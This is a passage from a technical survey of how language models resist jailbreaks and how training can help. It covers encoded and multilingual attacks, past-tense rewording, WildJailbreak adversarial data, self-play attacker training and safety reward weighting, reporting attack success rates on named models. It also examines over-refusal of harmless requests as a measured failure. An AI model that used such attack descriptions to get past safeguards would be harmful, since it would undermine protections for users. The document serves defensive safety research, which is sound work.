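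Training on only 100 pairs of answers, translated into each language, cut attack success on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it only to 14.7%. The quality of the target mattered a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali preference as the standard for the other languages, attack success rose to 58.2%.

Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public version of this model and found no gain. By their judge, it gave harmful answers to 3.9% of non-English MultiJail requests, compared with 3.3% for the Llama model it was built on. The two teams tested somewhat different languages and defined a successful attack differently. Zhao and colleagues counted any reply other than a meaningful refusal, even an irrelevant one. Some of their improvement may therefore come from the model learning to refuse in Bengali or Swahili where it used to reply irrelevantly.

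## Encoded text: do refusals track the harm or the format?

Encoding a request means rewriting it in other characters by a reversible rule, such as replacing letters with digits or shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Encodings are the clearest test of mismatched generalization because they change the characters but keep every word in its place. Translation changes the words too, and the model may be weaker in the other language. Researchers can also check that the model can read an encoded request by asking it to write the request out in plain letters.

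That check rules out many encodings for small models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B cannot decode Base64, the format that got past GPT-4 in 2023, and that none of the models tested could decode a common letter-shifting cipher.

Refusals need a harmless control too. Suppose the publisher's chatbot refuses to name the murderer when a reader asks in look-alike letters from another alphabet. Asking who narrates the book, in the same letters, would show whether it recognized the first question or refused because of the letters.

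### Harmless requests in the same encoding

Researchers who test attacks that transform the input seldom test harmless requests transformed the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, read eleven papers on such attacks, and only one reported how often models wrongly treated transformed harmless requests as unsafe. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless prompt as a control in 2023.

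Zhang and colleagues sent four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and its 100 harmless requests on the same themes. They sent the requests first in plain text and then with Cyrillic look-alikes replacing Latin letters. The encoded requests came inside a short template announcing the encoding, as is usual in such tests. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refused every harmful request and no harmless ones would have a gap of +1.

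| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | +0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | +0.81 | 91% | 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | +0.79 | 93% | 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | +0.37 | 91% | 63% | +0.28 |

A test with only harmful encoded requests would rank Llama as the safest of the four models, although Llama refuses harmless encoded requests just as often. It would also rate Mistral about equal to Qwen, even though Mistral answers most harmful plain-text requests. Refusal rates on harmful requests span 57 percentage points across the models in plain text and only 8 when encoded, which is barely more than chance would produce among four identical models. On harmless requests, the spread grows from 15 points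 to 69. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests clearly shrank in three of the models, but Mistral's decrease of 0.09 could be noise.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode the harmful requests, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of them, so an inability to read the encoded text doesn't explain the refusals. Three of the models decoded the harmless requests about equally well, and Tülu did somewhat worse (78%, compared with 88% of the harmful ones).

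The result depends on the encoding. In a second encoding, Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Qwen's gap was +0.77 and Tülu's was +0.38. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything. The failure that such tests usually look for also returned, since Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests. It is unknown how many of its other replies were harmful. Zhang and colleagues report no attack success rates because their judge for those flagged more than 60% of the replies to plain harmless requests.

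Of the seven encodings the team screened, only look-alike letters passed every check on all four models, none of which is near the frontier. With 100 prompts in each condition, differences under about 15 points are hard to separate from noise, and the team chose its thresholds using the same prompts it reports results on.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

"Refusal" also has a broad meaning in these figures, because the judge was told to include replies that only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two other language models relabelled a sample of 200 replies and classed roughly half to two-thirds of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Zhang and colleagues discard any condition in which repetition distorts the gap, but this does not remove irrelevant replies. Llama's 99% is therefore best understood as the share of requests it failed to engage with.

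How a study defines refusal can reverse its finding. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 200 harmful requests in Arabic and the same requests in Arabizi, the Latin letters and digits that many Arabic speakers use online. On average the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic and 25.4% in Arabizi. Counting every Arabizi reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack would put the success rate at about 75%. But 64.2% of the Arabizi replies were off topic, and Zhang and colleagues' rule would count those as refusals, raising the refusal rate to about 90%. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies in the study, which also covered Hindi and English, contained specific, usable harmful content, and no model exceeded 4.5% on any of the rewritten forms.

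Bin Safi also tested comprehension without letting the models reply. Each model was given an Arabizi request with four similar candidate meanings, and its choice was the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It refused only 5% of the same requests, so when replying it mostly didn't use the meaning it could recover.

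Bin Safi argues that safety examples in more scripts don't address the main failure in models that read those scripts poorly, because it happens before refusal becomes relevant. The examples should help models that read the scripts fluently. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the study, had the highest rate of on-topic replies to harmful Arabizi requests (14.0%), so true mismatched generalization may become a larger part of the problem as models improve.

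### Separating the template from the characters

The encoded requests in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison differ from the plain ones in both characters and template. To separate the effects of the two, the team added a third condition that put the encoded requests' template around ordinary text. The figures come from a new run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Template only | Template and encoding | Gap: plain | Template only | Template and encoding |
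|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

The template alone, with no characters changed, makes Llama lose 0.67 of its gap. When the template announces an encoding, Llama refuses most harmless requests, even though the text that follows is readable. Most of Tülu's loss also comes from the template. The template has almost no effect on Qwen, whose loss of 0.25 comes from the changed characters.

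The template-only condition is a little artificial, because it labels unencoded text as encoded. A model might reasonably respond by repeating the text, as Mistral did in 38% of its replies in this condition, and the judge counts that as a refusal. Still, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) also found that surface features can trigger refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, appending certain words to a harmless plain-text prompt was enough to make a model refuse it.

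Developers would need to fix the two models differently. Llama seems to have learned that mentions of encodings signal an attack, so it needs training on harmless requests that mention them. Qwen needs training on the characters themselves.

### Following one model through its training

The four models differ in data, training method and starting point, so we can't tell from comparing them what makes the gap large or small. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version after each training stage, all built on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on each version, including the one from the last stage, RL with automatically checked rewards.

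| | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Encoded gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Shortfall (plain minus encoded) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Between the first and last versions, the plain gap rises by 0.25 and the encoded gap by 0.26, so the shortfall is almost unchanged. The 95% interval for the encoded improvement is 0.14 to 0.38, well above zero. A test with only harmful encoded requests would have missed this improvement, because refusals of those requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five prompts. If anything, its results would have suggested that the model had become slightly less safe.

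Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu 3's training mix includes contrastive harmless data, meaning safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Zhang and colleagues credit this data for the fall in refusals of harmless plain-text requests from 45% to 16%, which is plausible, although they had no version trained without it for comparison. The benefit carried over to encoded text, where refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, but that is still high for requests the model can mostly decode.

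The shortfall ended about where it started, but it widened during DPO and narrowed during RL. DPO raised the plain gap by 0.24 and the encoded gap by only 0.09, and RL then added 0.17 to the encoded gap and almost nothing to the plain one. It's unclear why rewards from automatic checks would help with encoded text, and with 100 prompts per condition, the change at each stage is uncertain. The pipeline looks better when the gaps are compared as a ratio, since the encoded gap rose from 36% of the plain gap after SFT to 58% at the end.

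### What encoded training data would need to contain

The obvious way to broaden the safety data is to encode harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. A short calculation suggests why this could go wrong. Suppose a model ignores what an encoded request means and refuses any text in that encoding with probability $p$. If a fraction $q$ of the encoded training examples are harmful, its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is

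$$L(p) = -\,q \ln p \;-\; (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

As in the earlier worst case of over-refusal, the lowest loss comes at $p = q$. When every encoded example is harmful, $q$ is 1, and the model reaches zero loss by refusing everything in that format, so training doesn't reward reading the request. With nine harmful examples to each harmless one, a model that goes by format alone has a loss of at least 0.33, and with equal numbers, at least 0.69. A model that reads the requests can get close to zero in every case, so adding matched benign pairs rewards reading. The harmless examples should share the topics of the harmful ones, or the model could learn to refuse a topic instead.

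This argument is an inference from how the loss works and from the harm gap results. In 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have trained a chat model on encoded matched pairs and then measured its refusals in encodings it had not seen.

The nearest evidence comes from a separate safety classifier. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label Russian and English text as safe or unsafe, applying eight kinds of disguise to both harmful and harmless examples. On the undisguised Russian test prompts, it wrongly flagged 5.3% of harmless requests and missed 4.1% of harmful ones. When the prompts were disguised, those rates rose to 13.9% and 12.3%. The classifier still labelled most disguised requests correctly, but the experiment doesn't show how much the harmless examples contributed to that.

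Transfer to unseen disguises was uneven. An earlier version of the classifier missed 35.7% of harmful requests in Russian typed as though the keyboard were set to English, and 62.6% when the team left that disguise out of the training data. Of two disguises new to the finished classifier, it handled all-lowercase text well but missed 30.7% of harmful requests in an informal rewriting. In later rounds of data, whenever the team reduced one kind of error on disguised text, the other increased. This could be due to the classifier's small size as much as its data.

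A model might need to train on many more encodings before it can handle new ones. In *ALICE* (2025), researchers trained a network to solve substitution ciphers, varying the number of ciphers while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. The network handled unseen ciphers well after training on 1,500 ciphers but not after training on 1,000. This is only an analogy, since the network was learning to decode, while a chat model may already be able to decode and only need to connect that ability to its refusals.

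The same design could test safety data. Researchers could train one copy of a chat model on encoded harmful requests alone and another on the same number of examples in matched pairs. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests monitoring systems on unseen ciphers from both familiar and new families, and a test of refusal training could use the same split. It would also need to report the harm gap.

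### Decoding before answering

Another option is to turn the encoded request into plain text, which existing safety training covers. Bin Safi had five models first rewrite each request in its usual script and then answer the rewritten version. Refusals of harmful requests rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B's refusals of Hindi requests in a standard Latin spelling rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% in the original script. The gains on Arabizi were much smaller, typically 6 to 10 points, because its spelling is irregular and the models often decoded it wrongly. The test used only harmful requests, 50 per script, so the harm gap can't be calculated.

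Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can do this unprompted. In the talk *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei, who had since joined OpenAI, argued that an ordinary chat model has to decode the text, follow the instruction and judge its safety all at once, while a reasoning model can do these one at a time. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training o1 on the text of the company's safety policies and on reasoning about them. In one example, o1 decodes a request, checks it against policy and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4o, and that it generalized well to unfamiliar situations. But OpenAI measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose prompts are plain text, so the result doesn't show how o1 treats harmless encoded requests.

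Whether decoding is enough depends on whether the model still represents harm internally when the text is encoded, and the evidence is mixed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to read five unusual ciphers. Simple classifiers of the model's internal activity, built beforehand, separated harmful from harmless encoded requests almost perfectly without retraining. Zhang and colleagues first got a similar result but withdrew it because their classifier had trained on the plain versions of the same requests. It did much worse on requests it had not seen. If the model has information about harm but doesn't use it, developers need to train the model to act on it, but if the encoding degrades that information, they probably need more training examples in that encoding.

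### The case for refusing all encoded text

A developer could also accept a harm gap of zero. Few people have an honest reason to write to a chatbot in Cyrillic look-alikes, so refusing all such text would stop the attack and inconvenience almost nobody. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this policy, and say only that a test should be able to distinguish it from good judgement. Applying the policy outside the model also takes little computation. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes filtering encoded prompts by their average number of characters per token, which drops when text is so unusual that the model has to process it in small fragments.

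The argument is much weaker for scripts that people use every day. Arabic and Hindi speakers routinely write in Latin letters, and a model that treated this as an attack would refuse requests written in their usual spelling. Russian speakers also produce the keyboard-layout disguise by accident when they forget to switch layouts.

Refusing all encoded text may not be a reliable defense, because a model has to recognize each format it refuses. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters but 59% of those in bold letters. Refusing by format can also block harmless requests, as when Llama refused 83% of ordinary requests because of the template around them.

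For look-alike letters, the developer doesn't have to choose, because software can replace them with the originals before the model reads the text. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, includes such a step, which also changes digits used as letters back into letters. The paper describes its test as partly a closed loop, because the step undoes disguises that the developers applied themselves. The step doesn't protect against encodings the developer hasn't anticipated.

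## Training on known and generated jailbreaks: how far the protection carries

Replacing look-alike letters undoes one kind of disguise, but most jailbreaks hide a request in ordinary prose, where software has nothing to convert back. For these, developers use adversarial training. They collect or generate attacks that work on the current model, pair each one with a safe answer, retrain the model, and then look for attacks that still work. As an objective, this is

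$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\; \ell\big(\theta;\, a(x),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is a way of disguising it, $A$ is the set of disguises that the search can produce, and $\ell$ is the same loss as in the weighted sum. The inner step searches for the disguise that works best on the current model, and the outer step trains the model to resist it. Disguises outside $A$ are not part of the objective. Because every $x$ is harmful, a model that refuses everything reaches the lowest possible loss.

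### Four kinds of training example

WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 examples, is meant to address both problems. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how its developers used GPT-4 to list the tactics in about 17,000 hostile prompts from public chatbot logs. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests, and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The set therefore contains both harmful and harmless requests, in plain and disguised forms.

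To test whether a model needs all four kinds of data in WildJailbreak, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples without refusals, plus different parts of the dataset.

| Safety examples added | Plain harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Disguised harmful requests answered (WildJailbreak) | Human-written jailbreaks answered (DAN) | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
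| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

A model trained only on plain examples still answers more than half of disguised harmful requests, and one trained only on disguised examples answers a fifth of plain harmful ones. Without harmless examples, the model refuses most harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The evidence for including plain harmless examples is weaker, because leaving them out of a training run on plain requests raised refusals on a separate set of harmless lookalikes only from 6.4% to 10.4%.

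The DAN column best shows how far the protection carries, because its prompts come from a separate collection, while WildJailbreak's test prompts come from the same process as its training prompts. Training on all four kinds cut attack success by 98% on WildJailbreak's own test and by 79% on DAN. Leaving out the harmless examples made the DAN result much worse. As with encoded text, a model trained that way can refuse anything in WildJailbreak's style, which would help little against jailbreaks in another style. The harmful-only run probably also had less safety data in total, which may explain part of the difference.

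### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that harmful requests often get past refusal training when reworded as questions about the past, a gap that nobody seems to have trained against. They had a language model reword each of 100 requests up to 20 times and counted a request as answered if any rewording worked. Attack success on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the original requests to 88% with rewording. Under a stricter judge, the rate with rewording was 65%. A single rewording was enough for 57% of requests. Questions about the future succeeded less often, at 61% with 20 attempts.

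The developers of R2D2, one of the models in the study, had adversarially trained it against an automated attack that searches for strings of characters to append to a request. This training didn't protect it from requests reworded in the past tense, which raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. That was the highest rate of the eight models in the main comparison, though R2D2 was also the least safe of them on plain requests. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, the rate rose from 2% to 78%, although many of its answers were less specific than those of ordinary models.

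Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing too often, and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals as a share of fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
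|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every run used the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 19,000 at the lowest dose to 900 at the highest, so the rows differ in the balance of objectives but not in coverage. At the lowest dose, the new examples stopped two-thirds of the successful attacks and raised over-refusal by 3 points. Stopping the rest raised over-refusal by another 16 points, and the two highest doses made the model refuse far more without making it any safer.

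The protection carried over to requests outside the training data, but the team tested it only in the tense used in training. The data also had no harmless questions about the past paired with helpful answers. WildJailbreak's results suggest that including such examples would have reduced the over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

### Which jailbreaks work depends on the training run

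Developers usually collect attacks on one model and use them to train its successor. This works best if both models have the same weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 150 small models with 1 billion parameters each.

The base models came from 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues trained two copies of each base model with the same SFT and DPO, including safety training, changing only the order of the examples. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 answers from each trained model and recorded how often it failed to refuse. The correlations below compare these rates between pairs of models,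 with a correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreak on one model is also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither run nor data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it gets past the model at least nine times in ten. Changing the pretraining run makes much more difference than also changing the data. The random seed doesn't fully determine the result. When the team repeated a run from its original seed, small differences in how the processors did the calculations lowered the correlation to about 0.84.

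The most effective attack also differs between models. The prompts include 91 attack templates, each wrapped around several harmful requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A developer who pretrains a new model and trains it against the jailbreak that worked best on the old one may therefore be focusing on the wrong jailbreak.

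These correlations reflect which prompts succeed, not how many, so two models could correlate perfectly even if one answered twice as many harmful requests as the other. The number of successes depended more on the data. Differences between data recipes accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average jailbreak success rates, and differences between pretraining runs for about 32%, though both estimates are uncertain. Old jailbreaks can also still work despite these correlations. On the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from another run of the same data failed to refuse 93% as often as the first model.

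The classifier that judged the answers missed many refusals. It reported that the models failed to refuse 53% of the time, but human labels suggest the rate was about 28%. Still, people who labelled a sample of answers from four models also found that models from the same run agreed more closely with each other. Chang and colleagues got similar results with smaller models, but it is unknown whether these results hold for models near the frontier.

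### Swapping the safety data

All 150 models had been trained on Tülu 3's safety data, which includes about 50,000 WildJailbreak examples. Chang and colleagues retrained some of the base models, replacing all 110,800 safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public sets. They kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts and the rest of the training the same. If safety data affected all jailbreaks alike, the swap should have changed the pattern of successful jailbreaks about equally on every kind of prompt.

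| Pair of models | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate pretraining runs, same safety data | 0.854 | 0.773 |

On WildJailbreak prompts, changing the safety data mattered far more than changing the pretraining run. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, it mattered slightly less than changing the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues note that this difference is consistent with the removed data having included WildJailbreak's own training prompts. It suggests that training on jailbreak examples mostly changes a model's behaviour on similar prompts and leaves its particular weaknesses on other prompts largely unchanged.

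The swap also made the models safer overall, which the team hadn't expected and narrow protection alone wouldn't predict. By the classifier's count, the models without any WildJailbreak data in SFT failed to refuse 25% of the time, down from 49% before the swap. One possible reason is that WildJailbreak's disguised harmless examples teach a model to answer text that looks like a jailbreak, which also lets some real jailbreaks through. Comparing refusals of harmless requests in the same style would help settle this. The classifier's errors make the size of the drop uncertain, and the split between kinds of prompt was unplanned and based on three base models from one data recipe.

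### Training an attacker alongside the model

A fixed set of jailbreaks goes out of date as the model learns to refuse them. Self-play safety training replaces it with an attacker that keeps learning. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to mislead the defender while keeping its intent. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

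The attacker earns a reward for drawing out a harmful answer, and also for getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. The defender's rewards are the reverse, so a defender that refuses everything loses whenever the request is harmless. Half of the starting requests are harmless. RL updates the model in both roles during play.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely if play reaches an equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a bare refusal always scores zero. Because the defender could guarantee a score of zero by refusing everything, its equilibrium strategy must score at least zero against the worst prompt the attacker can find. But the reward model determines what counts as safe, so the guarantee covers encoded requests only if the reward model can decode them. Training may also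 stop well short of an equilibrium.

The experiments compare training by self-play to training by RL against a fixed set of attacks. Both versions in the table were also trained to imitate some ordinary conversations, to preserve their general helpfulness.

| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
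| Trained on fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak and HarmBench and no better on DAN, but the share of harmless requests answered was about 2 points lower. Against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each failure, attack success fell from 21.8% for the original model to 10.8%. Against an attack that unfolds over a whole conversation, it fell only from 76% to 66%, probably because the model had trained on single messages. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play cut the success rate of DAN attacks to 4.0%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 37% to 21%.

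Using two separate models can give larger gains. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, which still answered 94.4% of disguised harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B ended with a similar attack success rate on WildJailbreak (6.4%), but the share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and 42% of DAN attacks still worked on it.

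Most of the improvement also remained when Paulus and colleagues let the attacker rewrite requests but didn't train it to get better at jailbreaking. Qwen's rate on WildJailbreak was then 16.6%. Replacing the judge, which compares two answers, with one that scores each answer separately raised the rate more, to 30.8%.

Attackers tend to reuse a few tactics that work, which limits what the defender can learn. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of the time. Under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%, but the attacks were still only about as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found a similar loss of variety with a different RL method. Their best defender cut attack success by 75% on WildJailbreak but only by 39% on DAN,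 and they suggest the attacker's narrow range may explain the gap. Two existing techniques for keeping the attacker's output varied didn't solve the problem.

### Incomplete coverage and the attacker's cost

No training set can contain every jailbreak, especially when attackers combine tactics, as in the attacks that worked best for Wei and colleagues. WildJailbreak's 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million pairs and 31 billion combinations of three, but its training data contains only 82,728 disguised harmful examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also consider it impossible to include every rewording of a harmful request, so safety training has to generalize from a few examples of each.

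In one respect, the problem is less serious than it looks from these numbers. The model trained on all the types of example in WildJailbreak resisted 98% of new test prompts that combined tactics from the same pool, so it evidently didn't need to see each combination. The past-tense results point to a more serious difficulty: a very simple tactic can be effective and still be missing from everyone's list.

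A defender can reply that coverage need not be complete if it makes jailbreaks hard enough to find. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives times of about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models from different providers, and attributes improvements mainly to effort and investment, not to more capable models. Such tests cover a developer's safeguards as a whole, which can include separate classifiers, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributes.

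Studies of smaller models isolate that contribution better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how much computation attackers and defenders need when developers adversarially train spam classifiers. For a model of a given size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling their own. Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending. But when the attack text moved from the end of the message to the beginning, no model's protection carried over reliably. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly reports that training against a weak attack failed to bring a stronger attack's success rate down to 10% for classifiers of any size. For chat models, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that larger models take more computation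 to attack, but jailbreaks do not necessarily become correspondingly less successful.

The argument that training protects models by increasing the effort an attack takes is also weaker when attackers share what they find. One expert can spend days on a universal jailbreak that thousands of people then copy, and results from separate pretraining runs suggest that it could keep much of its effect on the developer's next model. Sharing also exposes the jailbreak to the developer, who can add it to the training data. In the past-tense experiment, 394 examples were enough to stop most of the attacks.

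## Changing the weight of safety in reinforcement learning

In RL, developers can change the balance of objectives directly, through the reward. The simplest method scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ separately for helpfulness and safety, then adds the scores with a fixed weight:

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$$

Fixed sums like this are still in use. *RAPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, adds a safety score of −1, 0 or 1 to a general score of −1 or 1, with equal weights.

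### Why one weight is not enough

The weight $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose the publisher's chatbot always earns one more point of helpfulness for answering than for refusing, and an imperfect safety scorer gives these extra points for refusing:

| Request | Safety points gained by refusing | Refusing scores higher when λ is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the murderer? | 2.0 | above 0.5 |
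| Summarize every chapter, including the last | 0.2 | above 5 |
| Who narrates the last book? | 0.3 | above 3.3 |

The chatbot should refuse the first two requests and answer the third. But any weight $\lambda$ high enough to make it refuse to summarize the last chapter also makes it refuse to name the narrator. The scorer ranks that harmless question as riskier than the disguised harmful one, and changing $\lambda$ can't reverse the ranking.

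Training with many different weights and plotting the resulting safety and helpfulness gives a trade-off curve. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) traced such a curve for a small model trained to follow an Arab publisher's content policy. Its reward model multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores instead of adding them, so an answer that scores near zero on either gets almost no reward. This reward model gave a better trade-off than the competing ones across the range of emphasis on safety that was tested.

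Testing each method at only one weight would not have shown this. At the default setting, their model scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, while using Llama-3.1-8B as the safety scorer gave 0.92 and 3.80. Either scorer could be the better one at a different weight. Changing the weight moves a model along its curve of safety against helpfulness, and a better curve requires a scorer that recognizes harm more accurately.

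### A weight that adjusts during training

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the fixed weight with one that rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with each other more often (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A cost above zero means that an answer is harmful. Training then aims for

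$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the limit on the average cost. In practice, the model maximizes $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$ along with the usual KL penalty, and $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C}_k - \tau)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight changes. Dai and colleagues started their last round of training with $\lambda = 1$ and used $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\tau = -3$. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is on the harmless side of zero but 2 above the limit. Then $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08 and $\lambda$ to 1.083, so the cost's share of the objective grows from 50% to 52%. If the average cost stays at −1, the next step raises $\lambda$ to 1.18. An average cost of −5 would instead have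 lowered $\lambda$ to 0.92 in the first step, giving helpfulness more influence.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. But from the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adjustable weight alone.

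Comparing the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 isolates its effect better. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. Fixed weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still not as good as those of the adjustable weight. This is a little surprising, because once $\lambda$ settles, the training objective is the same as with a fixed weight of that size. The advantage may come from the changes in $\lambda$ during training, or the best fixed weight may not have been among the seven.

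At any moment, $\lambda$ is still one number for all prompts, and the limit applies only to the average cost. If 95 answers have a cost of −4 each and five successful jailbreaks have a cost of +10 each, the average is −3.3 and the model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer but considered that hard to do with RL. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter successors, including one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

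### Treating harmful and harmless prompts differently

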